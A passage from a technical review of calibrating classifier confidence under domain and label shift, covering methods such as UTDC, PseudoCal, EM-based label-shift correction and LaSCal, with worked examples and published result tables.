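Li and colleagues tested the estimators on 18 sets of shifted images. Their method, which uses CLIP as a second model, was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for ATC, 12.3 for average confidence and 13.8 for importance weighting. When they replaced CLIP's output with random numbers, the error rose to 8.1 points, so most of the gain over ATC came from CLIP. But the best method that needed no second model was off by only 6.7 points, and the ranking changed from one dataset to another. The CLIP method did better than ATC on natural variants of CIFAR-10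 (2.1 points against 12.0) but worse than average confidence on shifted versions of MNIST (12.4 against 2.0).

An average error of 6.5 points seriously limits calibration. If the operators match the average confidence exactly to an estimate that far off, the ECE will be at least 0.065.

### Unsupervised target domain calibration

Penso and Goldberger's method, unsupervised target domain calibration or UTDC, estimates an accuracy for each confidence level instead of one overall average. It uses adaptive ECE, which puts the same number of examples into every bin. The steps are:

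1. Measure the source accuracy $A_s$ and estimate the target accuracy $\hat{A}_t$ with one of the methods above.
2. Sort the source examples by confidence into $M$ equal bins and measure the accuracy $A_{s,m}$ in each.
3. Multiply every bin's accuracy by the same ratio to get an estimate for the target:

$$\hat{A}_{t,m} = A_{s,m}\cdot\frac{\hat{A}_t}{A_s}.$$

4. Sort the target examples into $M$ equal bins too, and compute the average confidence $C_{t,m}(T)$ in each bin for many values of $T$.
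5. Keep the $T$ that minimizes $\sum_m |\hat{A}_{t,m} - C_{t,m}(T)|$.

In the earlier two-bin example, suppose the model is right on 95% of the more confident half of the source answers and 65% of the other half, or 80% overall. The ratio is $0.65/0.80 \approx 0.81$, so the estimated target accuracies are 0.77 and 0.53. The best temperature is then 1.8, which turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.77 and 0.7 into 0.62. This temperature is well below the 2.4 from matching the overall average, because no single temperature fits both bins and changing $T$ affects the more confident bin more.

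Without labels, UTDC depends on a correct accuracy estimate and on the assumption that a single ratio holds at every confidence level. Penso and Goldberger support this assumption with a chart of the accuracy in each bin for one change of domain, from clip art to product images. A model could easily violate the assumption by staying accurate on its most confident answers while doing much worse on the others.

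They tested UTDC on nine moves between domains in Office-Home, using networks trained with three methods that push the two domains' features to be similar. The accuracy estimates came from the 50 distorted source sets. The table shows the average adaptive ECE on the target.

| Training method | No calibrator | Source temperature | UTDC | UTDC with true accuracy | Fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
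| CDAN+E | 0.313 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.052 |
| DANN+E | 0.300 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| DANN | 0.240 | 0.137 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.024 |

UTDC did better than the source temperature because its temperatures were closer to those fitted with target labels. With CDAN+E, the average temperature was 1.87 when fitted on the source, 2.50 with UTDC and 2.86 when fitted with target labels. A source fit reflects the model's higher accuracy on the source, so its $T$ is too small and leaves the model overconfident on the target, as in the example. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis that also covers UTDC, explains why such overconfidence is dangerous in medical imaging. A hospital may send only the low-confidence images to a physician, so a confident mistake escapes review.

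Penso and Goldberger write that UTDC did better than the other methods on every task, but in their results it beat the source temperature in only 23 of the 27 combinations of move and training method. Its error was 0.186 on the move from product images to ordinary photographs with DANN, compared with 0.109 for the source temperature and 0.159 for the uncorrected network. Even when UTDC was given the true target accuracy, its error on that move was 0.126, about ten times the 0.012 reached with target labels. Because that accuracy was exact, most of the remaining error must come from the assumption of a single ratio.

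Penso and Goldberger also ran UTDC with three accuracy estimators. Projection Norm, the third, trains a new network on the old one's target predictions and measures how far its parameters move. These are averages over the three training methods, for Office-Home and VisDA:

| Accuracy estimate | Error of the estimate, Office-Home | Adaptive ECE, Office-Home | Error of the estimate, VisDA | Adaptive ECE, VisDA |
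|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted source sets | 0.033 | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.078 |
| ATC | 0.051 | 0.101 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| Projection Norm | 0.063 | 0.116 | 0.063 | 0.102 |
| True accuracy | 0 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.023 |

On both collections, a better accuracy estimate gave better calibration. But the best estimator differed between them, and operators without target labels would not know which one to pick.

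### Replacing the labels: unsupervised temperature scaling and PseudoCal

The operators can also invent labels for the target inputs and fit the temperature to those, instead of estimating an accuracy. If the labels are the model's own predictions, every answer counts as correct, so the log loss falls as $T$ approaches zero and all the confidences approach 1.

Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019) made an early attempt to get around this with unsupervised temperature scaling, in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*. Their method counts each target image as an example of several classes. The predicted class gets a weight of 1, and each other class is weighted by its odds under the model, rescaled so that the weights fit the known class proportions. The method then picks the temperature that minimizes the weighted log loss.

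The method uses class proportions in place of the missing labels, so these must be known and unchanged in the target domain. It also assumes that the model's only fault is the scale of its logits. Known proportions are weak evidence about errors, since a classifier can predict every class exactly as often as it occurs and still be wrong on most images. Without domain shift, the method improved the log loss for all 12 networks that Mozafari and colleagues tested, but always by less than ordinary temperature scaling with labels. For one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the log loss from 0.290 to 0.285, while scaling with labels lowered it to 0.222. On rotated digits and noisy photographs, the researchers report a better Brier score than with a temperature fitted on the source domain.

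PseudoCal, by Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Calibration*, creates artificial examples that the model can get wrong. The operators need only the finished model and the unlabeled target images:

1. Record the model's predicted class for every target image.
2. Pair images with different predicted classes and blend their pixels, with 65% from the first image and 35% from the second. The label of the blend is the predicted class of the first image.
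3. Run the model on the blends. An answer counts as correct if it matches the label of the blend.
4. Fit $T$ to these answers by ordinary temperature scaling, and apply it to the real target images.

For example, the model may label one photograph a mug and another a lamp. The blend counts as a correct answer if the model still labels it a mug, and as a wrong answer if the model labels it anything else, including a lamp.

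Hu and colleagues explain the idea by splitting the log loss into two parts. Suppose the model is right on $N_c$ of $N$ examples and wrong on $N_w$, with average losses $L_c$ and $L_w$. Then

$$L(T) = \frac{N_c}{N}\,L_c(T) + \frac{N_w}{N}\,L_w(T).$$

Correct answers lower the fitted $T$, and wrong answers raise it. If the blends have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the real images, they should give a similar temperature.

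This assumes that the model usually classifies images far from the boundary between two classes correctly and often misclassifies images near it. Blending in 35% of another image changes the predicted class of images near the boundary but not of those far from it. The share of blends that keep their label is therefore an implicit estimate of accuracy. If 60% keep it, the fit treats the model as 60% accurate.

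The same share of correct answers is still not enough to determine the temperature, which also depends on which answers are correct. Suppose again that half the confidences are 0.9, half are 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.65. If the model is right on 85% of the first group and 45% of the second, minimizing log loss gives $T \approx 1.7$. If it is right on 50% of the first and 80% of the second, the result is $T \approx 5.4$. The model's accuracy on the blends therefore has to be close to its accuracy on the real images at each confidence level. Hu and colleagues show a close match for one network on clip art images.

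They tested PseudoCal on networks from six training methods and four collections of images. DomainNet contains photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. These are the average ECE values on the target:

| Collection | No calibrator | Source temperature | PseudoCal | Fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| Office-31 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
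| VisDA | 0.162 | 0.127 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| DomainNet | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

PseudoCal removed more than half of the raw error in every collection, but it can increase the error when there is little to remove. When the target was the camera photographs in Office-31, it raised one network's ECE from 0.046 to 0.066, while a source temperature lowered it to 0.034. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the other methods they compared share it.

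PseudoCal's performance depends heavily on how the images are blended. Hu and colleagues compared several variants. On a move from photographs to clip art, where the raw ECE was 0.098, PseudoCal reduced it to 0.015, but blending images with the same predicted class raised it to 0.254, and using the predictions as labels without blending raised it to 0.470. Blending the network's internal features instead of the pixels made calibration worse than no correction in all nine comparisons. That is discouraging for text, since the operators can't average the words of two questions as they can average pixels.

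The 65% share is a setting too. A share closer to 50% produces more wrong answers and so a larger $T$, and one closer to 100% does the opposite. Hu and colleagues found that shares from 60% to 80% worked well, but they needed target labels to check this.

PseudoCal fails if the model is confidently and stably wrong. Hu and colleagues followed one network through its training:

| Target accuracy | ECE without a calibrator | ECE with PseudoCal |
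|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.215 | 0.739 |
| 11% | 0.077 | 0.349 |
| 37% | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| 49% | 0.223 | 0.037 |

At 2% accuracy, an ECE of 0.739 means PseudoCal raised the average confidence to roughly 0.76. Most of the blends must have kept their labels, even though nearly all the labels were wrong. A trained network can have a milder form of the same problem. On ImageNet sketches, PseudoCal lowered the ECE from 0.347 to 0.084 for a network with 34% accuracy, but only from 0.589 to 0.478 for one with 22% accuracy. A temperature fitted with target labels lowered the second network's ECE to 0.059, so temperature scaling could correct the problem.

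### The expectation consistency loss

The methods so far keep the trained model fixed and adjust one number afterwards. Dong and colleagues instead build a training loss from their condition that, at each confidence level, $q(x)$ has the same average in both domains, where $q(x)$ is the probability of a correct answer to input $x$. Because $q$ is unknown, they estimate it with a second output layer on the same network.

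The training works as follows:

1. Train the second output layer on labeled source data to estimate $q(x)$. The rest of the network stays fixed during this step.
2. Take a batch of source inputs and a batch of target inputs, and group both by the classifier's confidence.
3. In each group $j$, average the estimates of $q$ over the source inputs ($\bar{q}_{s,j}$) and over the target inputs ($\bar{q}_{t,j}$).
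4. Compute the loss

$$L_{\text{ecl}} = \sum_{j} w_j\,\bigl|\bar{q}_{s,j} - \bar{q}_{t,j}\bigr|,$$

where $w_j$ is the share of target inputs in group $j$.

5. Add a multiple of this loss to the ordinary classification loss on the source, and update the network.

In the example with easy and hard questions at confidence 0.8, a good second layer gives about 0.9 for easy questions and 0.5 for hard ones. Its outputs average 0.80 in the source and 0.60 in the target, so this confidence level adds 0.20 to the loss. The network can remove the gap by moving the easy and hard questions to different confidence levels, which no temperature can do.

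Small batches make the gap look larger than it is. If each group has only a few inputs, the two averages differ by chance even when the true averages are equal. Dong and colleagues therefore maintain running averages across batches and pull each new batch's estimates toward them.

The second output layer's estimates replace the missing labels. The layer learns only from source grades, so its estimates must remain accurate on target inputs. This requires that the shift between domains be covariate shift and that the layer was trained on enough inputs similar to the new ones. If it gives 0.9 to a kind of question that the model always gets wrong, the loss can be zero while the confidence is badly wrong. Because the second layer shares its features with the classifier, training may also lower the loss by making the estimates for easy and hard inputs more alike instead of separating their confidences.

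Dong and colleagues included the loss in their comparison on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, with each collection in turn as the target. These are the ECE values for two of their networks, averaged over ten runs:

| Target and network | No calibrator | Source temperature | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
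| MNIST, DenseNet40 | 0.234 | 0.216 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| USPS, LeNet-5 | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| USPS, DenseNet40 | 0.157 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| SVHN, DenseNet40 | 0.808 | 0.772 | 0.647 | 0.384 | 0.009 |

On MNIST and USPS, the loss was only slightly better than PseudoCal, which needs no retraining. Its advantage was large on SVHN, but the remaining errors of 0.215 and 0.384 are far too high to rely on the confidences. For SVHN, the second output layer had been trained only on handwriting, which looks very different from color photographs of house numbers. With LeNet-5, the distributionally robust method came close to the same result.

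Retraining changed the accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.1 percentage points across the digit tests. It also requires access to the model's parameters, so operators who only receive the model's answers and confidences can't use the loss. They could still match the average confidence to an estimated accuracy.

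## What if the share of correct answers changes?

Matching the average confidence to an estimated accuracy does not determine how right and wrong answers are spread over the confidence levels. Under label shift, the operators can use the new accuracy to compute the probability that an answer is correct at each confidence level. They can also estimate the new accuracy from the confidence scores of ungraded answers.

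### What label shift means for right and wrong answers

Treat "correct" ($Y=1$) and "incorrect" ($Y=0$) as two classes, and let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be the model's accuracy in the source and target domains. For a calibrator that sees only the confidence, label shift means that

$$P_s(S=s \mid Y=y) = P_t(S=s \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

A correct medical answer is then as likely to have confidence 0.9 as a correct trivia answer, and the same goes for wrong answers.

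The assumption fits best when the class causes the inputs, as an illness causes the signs on a chest X-ray. Correctness instead results from the question and the model, so no similar mechanism keeps the scores of right and wrong answers stable.

The assumption can still be roughly true for a language model. Suppose the model either remembers a fact or guesses, and its confidence depends only on which it does. If a quiz app adds questions about obscure people, the model guesses more often, but its guesses have the same confidence as before. The assumption is much less plausible if the new domain brings new kinds of error. An outdated answer, as in the health minister example, can be wrong and still have high confidence. Switching from free text to multiple choice can also change the confidence scores of wrong answers.

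### Multiplying the odds by a fixed ratio

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with confidence $s$ is correct in the target domain are

$$\frac{P_t(Y=1 \mid s)}{P_t(Y=0 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}.$$

The source odds have the same form, with $\pi_s$ in place of $\pi_t$. Dividing one by the other cancels the first factor, which is the same in both domains:

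$$\text{target odds} = r \times \text{source odds}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}.$$

If the scores are calibrated on the source, the source odds are $s/(1-s)$. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The odds of a correct answer then fall from 4 to 1.5, so $r = 1.5/4 = 0.375$. Multiplying the source odds by $r$ lowers a score of 0.8 from odds of 4 to 1.5, a confidence of 0.60, and a score of 0.9 from odds of 9 to 3.375, a confidence of about 0.77.

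On the logit scale, the correction adds $\ln r \approx -0.98$ to every score, which makes it Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.98. Temperature scaling instead divides the logit by a constant. A temperature of 3.4 also turns 0.8 into 0.60, but it changes other scores very differently.

| Raw confidence | Offset of −0.98 | Temperature of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
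| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The offset lowers every score but barely changes the most confident ones. The temperature pulls all scores toward 0.5, so it raises those below 0.5 even though the model has become less accurate.

### Estimating the new share from ungraded scores

The formula needs $\pi_t$, which the operators don't know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, introduced a procedure that estimates it from the target scores. According to Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, the problem arose when they were classifying land cover from remote-sensing images. The procedure is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method that alternates between guessing the missing labels and re-estimating the unknown quantity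 from those guesses. For right and wrong answers, it works as follows:

1. Start with the source accuracy as the estimate of the target accuracy.
2. Correct every target score with the formula above, using the current estimate for $\pi_t$.
3. Average the corrected scores. This average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the model uses two confidence levels, 0.9 and 0.4, and is calibrated on the source domain. There, 80% of its answers have confidence 0.9, so its accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$, and 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones have confidence 0.9. If accuracy drops to 0.60 under label shift, the share of answers with confidence 0.9 falls to $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70$, which is all the operators can see without labels.

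| Round | Current estimate | 0.9 becomes | 0.4 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first round returns the raw average confidence, 0.75, which is too high. Later rounds lower the estimate to the true accuracy, the value that makes the observed target scores most probable. Moreo notes that researchers now often use the procedure just to estimate class proportions, which it does very well.

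The procedure can't detect a change in accuracy if right and wrong answers have the same scores. When every answer has confidence 0.8, the first average is 0.8 and the estimate stays there, even if accuracy has dropped to 0.6.

A more serious failure occurs when the questions become harder and the model's confidence already reflects it. Suppose the model has confidence 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, and is calibrated on both. Easy questions make up 75% of the source and 25% of the target, so accuracy again falls from 0.80 to 0.60. This is covariate shift, and the raw scores are still calibrated. The procedure's first round correctly estimates accuracy at 0.60, but the second gives 0.40, the third gives 0.26, and the estimate eventually falls to zero. The procedure attributes the extra low scores to wrong answers, but they come from hard questions, which the model still gets right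 half the time. Afrin and Shihab found that the correction helped language-model judges under an artificially constructed label shift, but did harm on average when the judges moved between real tasks.

### Why the scores must be calibrated on the source

The correction treats each score as a true source probability, so any bias in the scores looks like a change in accuracy. Suppose the model with two confidence levels reports 0.95 instead of 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 0.4. On new questions from the source domain, where accuracy is still 0.80, the procedure's first average is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.88$, and later rounds push the estimate to 1.

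Modern neural networks are often miscalibrated, so the operators should fit a calibrator on source data before they run the procedure. In 2020, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proposed doing this with bias-corrected temperature scaling, which uses an offset for each class as well as a temperature. With only two outcomes, this amounts to Platt scaling, which makes average confidence equal to accuracy on the source. On source data, the first round then returns the starting value, and the procedure correctly estimates no shift.

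Another estimator needs no calibrated scores. Let $q$ be the share of target answers above some confidence threshold, $t$ the share of right source answers above it, and $f$ the share of wrong ones. Under label shift, $q = t\,\pi_t + f\,(1-\pi_t)$, so

$$\pi_t = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

In the example with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, this gives $(0.70-0.40)/(0.90-0.40) = 0.60$ in one step. Moreo traces this estimator to work by Forman in 2008 and notes that machine-learning researchers later rediscovered it as black-box shift estimation. The estimator can also show that the label-shift assumption is false, as in the covariate-shift example, where it gives an impossible accuracy of −0.27. However, an estimate between 0 and 1 doesn't prove that label shift holds.

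### LaSCal: estimating calibration error without target labels

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use label shift to estimate the calibration error itself. Their method, also called LaSCal, is for classifiers, so the classes are the true categories of the inputs, such as animal species, and each class $c$ has a weight $w_c$, its share of the target divided by its share of the source. For inputs to which the model gives probability $z$ of class $c$, the share that truly belong to the class is

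$$P_t(Y_c = 1 \mid z) = \frac{w_c\,P_s(z,\ Y_c=1)}{P_t(z)}.$$

The numerator comes from labeled source examples and the denominator from unlabeled target inputs. LaSCal sorts the probabilities into bins and estimates each quantity as the corresponding share of the data. It takes the weights from an existing label-shift estimator. The researchers mainly used a multiclass version of the threshold method, which pulls uncertain weights toward 1.

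The same calculation works with "correct" as the class. In the two-level example, $w = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Of all source answers, 72% are correct and have confidence 0.9, and 70% of target answers have that confidence. The estimated target accuracy is $0.75 \times 0.72/0.70 = 0.77$ at confidence 0.9 and, by the same formula, 0.20 at confidence 0.4. The raw calibration error is therefore $0.7 \times 0.13 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.15$.

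LaSCal then searches for the temperature with the lowest estimated error, averaged over classes. In the example, the best temperature is 1.8, which reduces the error from 0.15 to 0.07. The offset would have reduced it to zero. With several classes, unlike a temperature, the correction by Saerens and colleagues can change the predicted class. They present this as a benefit because it can improve accuracy.

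Popordanoska and colleagues tested LaSCal on two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), Amazon reviews with one to five stars, and pictures from wildlife cameras (iWildCam). The source classes were unbalanced in every case, while the target classes were all equally common. In the CIFAR source data, for example, the rarest class had a tenth as many images as the most common one. The table gives averages over four networks. The errors are based on squared gaps, summed over classes and multiplied by 100, so they aren't comparable with the ECE values in earlier sections.

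| Collection | No calibrator | Source temperature | TransCal | EM with bias-corrected temperature | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 6.53 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 56.37 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 10.25 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 14.67 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal beat the source temperature on all four collections, but it was clearly the best method only on CIFAR-100, where its large gain may partly come from flattening the probabilities. The researchers noticed that LaSCal chose a much higher temperature there than related methods did, and they suspect that the optimization was the cause. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability near 0.01. When the classes are equally common, these probabilities have almost no class-by-class calibration error, but they are useless as confidences.

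The gains were smaller for confidence in the predicted class. With one network on the Amazon reviews, ECE was 0.191 without a calibrator, 0.035 with either the source temperature or the EM method, and 0.028 with LaSCal.

Popordanoska and colleagues also compared the estimated error with the true one on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with and without tumors. The source had five tumor-free images for every tumor image, and the researchers shifted the target until it had four tumor images for every tumor-free one. The estimate stayed close to the true value but became noisier as the shift grew. It was least accurate, and tended to be too high, with only 1,000 examples from each domain. They suggest using about 4,000 examples for an accurate estimate.

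### How certain is the estimated share?

The threshold formula divides by $t-f$, so sampling errors grow when right and wrong answers have similar scores. In the two-level example, with 1,000 graded source answers and 1,000 ungraded target answers, the usual large-sample 95% interval for the target accuracy runs from 0.52 to 0.68. Across that interval, a raw score of 0.9 could become anything from 0.71 to 0.83. Even with unlimited target answers, the accuracy interval would run from 0.54 to 0.66, mainly because only 200 of the graded answers are wrong and $f$ is estimated from them.

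Large-sample intervals can be too narrow when data are scarce. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct intervals that are valid at any sample size, provided that label shift holds exactly. They first put bounds on every measured share, such as the proportion of source answers that are both correct and above the threshold. They then keep all the weights that are compatible with some values inside those bounds:

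$$\overline{C}\,w \ge \underline{q}, \qquad \underline{C}\,w \le \overline{q}, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

Here $C$ contains the source shares for each combination of predicted and true class, $q$ contains the share of each prediction in the target, and a line below or above a symbol marks its lower or upper bound. Because these conditions are linear, linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight.

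Intervals with this guarantee can be wide. For the two-level example with 1,000 answers from each domain, the 95% interval for target accuracy runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, if the source accuracy is known. In simulations by Li, Han and Ma, an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee gave intervals about 1.2 times as long as the new ones with two classes and nearly 2,000 times as long with 200. The width of the new intervals shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as much data from both domains.

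The researchers also built sets of labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time, using estimated weights and ignoring the uncertainty in them. With 100 examples from each domain, the sets contained the true label well under 90% of the time, even though the weights were right on average.

None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the label-shift assumption is false. In a test on street scenes from Singapore (source) and Boston (target), trailers made up 0.15% of objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston, which gives a weight of about 26. Even with weights computed from the true labels, the sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time, probably because objects of the same class look different in the two cities.

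## How do the methods compare on image and text classifiers?

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own method and chose the datasets, networks and competing methods. Methods designed for a change of domain do less well in comparisons by other researchers.

### Eight image tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared only existing methods in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 networks on eight image tasks and tested them on images from other hospitals, scanners or places, or in other styles. For example, they trained networks to grade eye disease on one collection of retina images and tested them on two others. The images came from three countries and were taken with equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to phone cameras.

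The researchers compared temperature scaling with three other calibrators. Isotonic regression fits an increasing step function to the source grades, and IROVaTS combines it with a form of temperature scaling. Energy-based scaling, designed for shifted images, computes a separate temperature for each image from its logits. The researchers also tested density-aware calibration, an add-on for shifts that adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from known examples. None of these methods uses unlabeled target images, so the study shows what operators can achieve without any target data, but not how importance weighting or accuracy matching would rank.

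Energy-based scaling normally uses a small set of extra images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues also gave these images to the other calibrators, to separate the effect of the images from that of the formula. They used photographs of textures, labeled each one as equally likely to belong to any class, and added about one for every ten source images.

A small example shows what this does. Suppose a two-class network gives every image a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of the source images. With one texture for every ten source images, also at confidence 0.9, the best adjusted confidence is

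$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.5}{11} \approx 0.86,$$

which corresponds to $T \approx 1.2$. If accuracy on the target is 0.80, the gap there shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. On the source, where there was no gap, there is now one of 0.04. The textures thus lower confidence by an amount that has nothing to do with the actual target.

For a single network, fitting the calibrator with added texture images was the most effective strategy that Roschewitz and colleagues tested. Calibrators fitted this way had the best ECE and Brier score under shift on all eight tasks, and their difference from calibrators fitted without textures was statistically significant. The calibrators that used textures did not differ significantly from one another, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based scaling. Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, hurt on tissue images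 when combined with two of the calibrators, and made little difference on three other tasks.

The textures helped even on medical images, which look nothing like them. That fits the example, where the textures only need to make the network produce confident predictions. As expected, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on the source, sometimes substantially worse, on five of the eight tasks. This matters only to operators who also use the calibrator on source inputs.

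Two other results suggest that a general reduction in confidence explains much of the benefit. On seven of the eight tasks, networks trained with two penalties on confident predictions, and no calibrator afterwards, had a lower ECE under shift than networks trained in any other way. On two of those tasks, their ECE was half that of networks trained ordinarily. The second result is that the textures often made calibration worse when the researchers averaged the predictions of three networks. Averaging already lowers confidence, so a further reduction probably goes too far. For such ensembles, the researchers recommend calibrating each network with an ordinary temperature before averaging. Ensembles calibrated this way, with networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, had the best calibration in the study.

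Operators also have to decide how many texture images to add. The best share varied by task, and Roschewitz and colleagues chose 10% by checking calibration on shifted images, which requires labels. They tested only image classifiers. A text classifier could use unrelated passages in the same way, but the study doesn't show how many it would need or whether it would be as confident on them.

Another image study, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), found that ordinary calibrators helped under mild distortions but could leave a network worse calibrated than no correction under severe ones. The difference between temperature scaling and more flexible calibrators also shrank as the distortions grew. A flexible calibrator can fit the source curve more closely, but this helps little once the target curve differs from it.

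### Converting calibration, counting and accuracy prediction

Moreo compared methods that use unlabeled target data, including several developed for estimating the share of positives or predicting accuracy. These can be adapted for calibration because the three problems are equivalent for two-class classifiers.

Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 reviews positive, and a perfect accuracy predictor gives its accuracy as 0.9 on those 60 and 0.8 on the other 40. Then 54 of the first group and 8 of the second are truly positive, so the share of positives is 62%. Repeating this calculation for all the reviews with the same raw score gives the share of positives among those reviews, which is the calibrated probability for that score. Conversely, averaging calibrated probabilities gives the share of positives, and calibrating separately on the reviews labeled positive and those labeled negative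 gives the accuracy.

The conversion needs an estimator that is right for every group of inputs with the same score, not just for the whole dataset. Moreo's practical versions sort the target inputs into five or six bins by score, estimate the share of positives in each, and smooth the results into an increasing curve.

TransCal fits a temperature using flattened importance weights. Under covariate shift, averaging its adjusted probabilities gave the best estimates of the share of positives of any method Moreo tested, but as a calibrator on the same data, it did no better than ordinary Platt scaling. Moreo suggests that TransCal's probabilities are right on average over a dataset but less informative within individual bins.

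### Rankings when the assumed shift is right or wrong

For covariate shift, Moreo used three language encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to classify the sentiment of reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Each collection served as the source for each of the other two. The test sets held 250 reviews each and ranged from all source to all target, with 100 sets for each of the 18 combinations of source, target and encoder. For label shift, Moreo trained four simpler classifiers on each of ten tables of data, such as chemical measurements of wines. These test sets differed only in their share of positives, which was drawn at random between 0 and 1.

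The table gives the average rank of selected methods among 16 under label shift, where 1 is best, and describes how they performed under covariate shift. EM alternates between correcting the scores and re-estimating the class shares. DMCal, Moreo's own method, finds the mix of positive and negative source scores that best matches the target scores, then calculates the share of positives in each bin of that mix.

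| Method | Designed for | Average rank, label shift | Result under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM with bias-corrected temperature | Label shift | 5.48 | Slightly better than plain EM, but behind other methods |
| EM | Label shift | 5.71 | Behind other methods |
| DMCal | Label shift | 5.77 | Reasonable on all the reviews |
| LaSCal | Label shift | 7.11 | Behind Platt scaling |
| Park and colleagues | Covariate shift | 7.31 | Behind Platt scaling |
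| TransCal | Covariate shift | 8.80 | Behind Platt scaling |
| Platt scaling on the source | No shift | 9.75 | Ahead of every dedicated calibrator |

When the data had label shift, methods that assume it could help a lot. Moreo measures error as the mean squared gap between score and share of positives, so an error of 0.01 means a typical gap of 0.10. On a tabular dataset with only 2% positives, a logistic regression had an error of 0.140 after Platt scaling, 0.051 with LaSCal and 0.010 with EM. But EM failed badly with some poorly calibrated classifiers. For a naive Bayes classifier on the yeast data, EM's error was 0.351, compared with 0.118 for Platt scaling, and fitting a bias-corrected temperature first did not help. The label-shift assumption was correct there, so the failure came from the classifier's scores.

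Both covariate-shift methods also beat Platt scaling under label shift. This can happen because a change in class proportions is also a covariate shift when the class is clear from the input, as in the CIFAR-10 test with known weights.

Under covariate shift, neither weighting method beat Platt scaling overall. Both beat it consistently when the source was Yelp, whose business reviews differ most in topic from the film reviews in the other two collections. Weighting may therefore be worthwhile when the shift is large, even though it does worse on average. The test design also helped Platt scaling, because on average half of each test set came from the source, where it had been calibrated.

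The best results under covariate shift came from methods adapted from the other two problems, but these did surprisingly little. One of them averages the raw scores in each bin and smooths the curve, so it stays close to the raw scores. Another, adapted from accuracy prediction, learns a correction from sample datasets, but Moreo drew these at random from the source, so they contained no real shift. The raw scores may have been hard to improve on, but Moreo did not include them as a baseline, so we can't tell from the study whether any method was worse than no calibration.

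Choosing the wrong assumption did the most harm when the goal was to estimate the share of positives. TransCal ranked first under covariate shift and last of 13 methods under label shift. Moreo notes that the two rankings of methods are nearly the reverse of each other, and concludes that operators should be fairly sure which shift they face before choosing a method. The contrast can't be attributed to the shift alone, though, because the data and classifiers also differed. All the text was in the covariate-shift tests and all the tables were in the label-shift tests.

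### Is importance weighting worse than doing nothing?

Penso and Goldberger write that existing calibrators for new domains are, in many cases, worse than no calibration. In their results section, they make the milder claim that methods based on importance weighting are slightly better than no calibration or a source temperature, but in some cases worse. They were promoting a competing method, UTDC, which uses an estimate of target accuracy, but they ran both weighting methods with the TransCal researchers' code.

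The table gives average adaptive ECE on the target domain for 60 combinations of image domain shift and training method. For DomainNet, it includes two of the three training methods.

| Collection | Cases | No calibrator | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Park and colleagues worse than no calibrator | TransCal worse than no calibrator |
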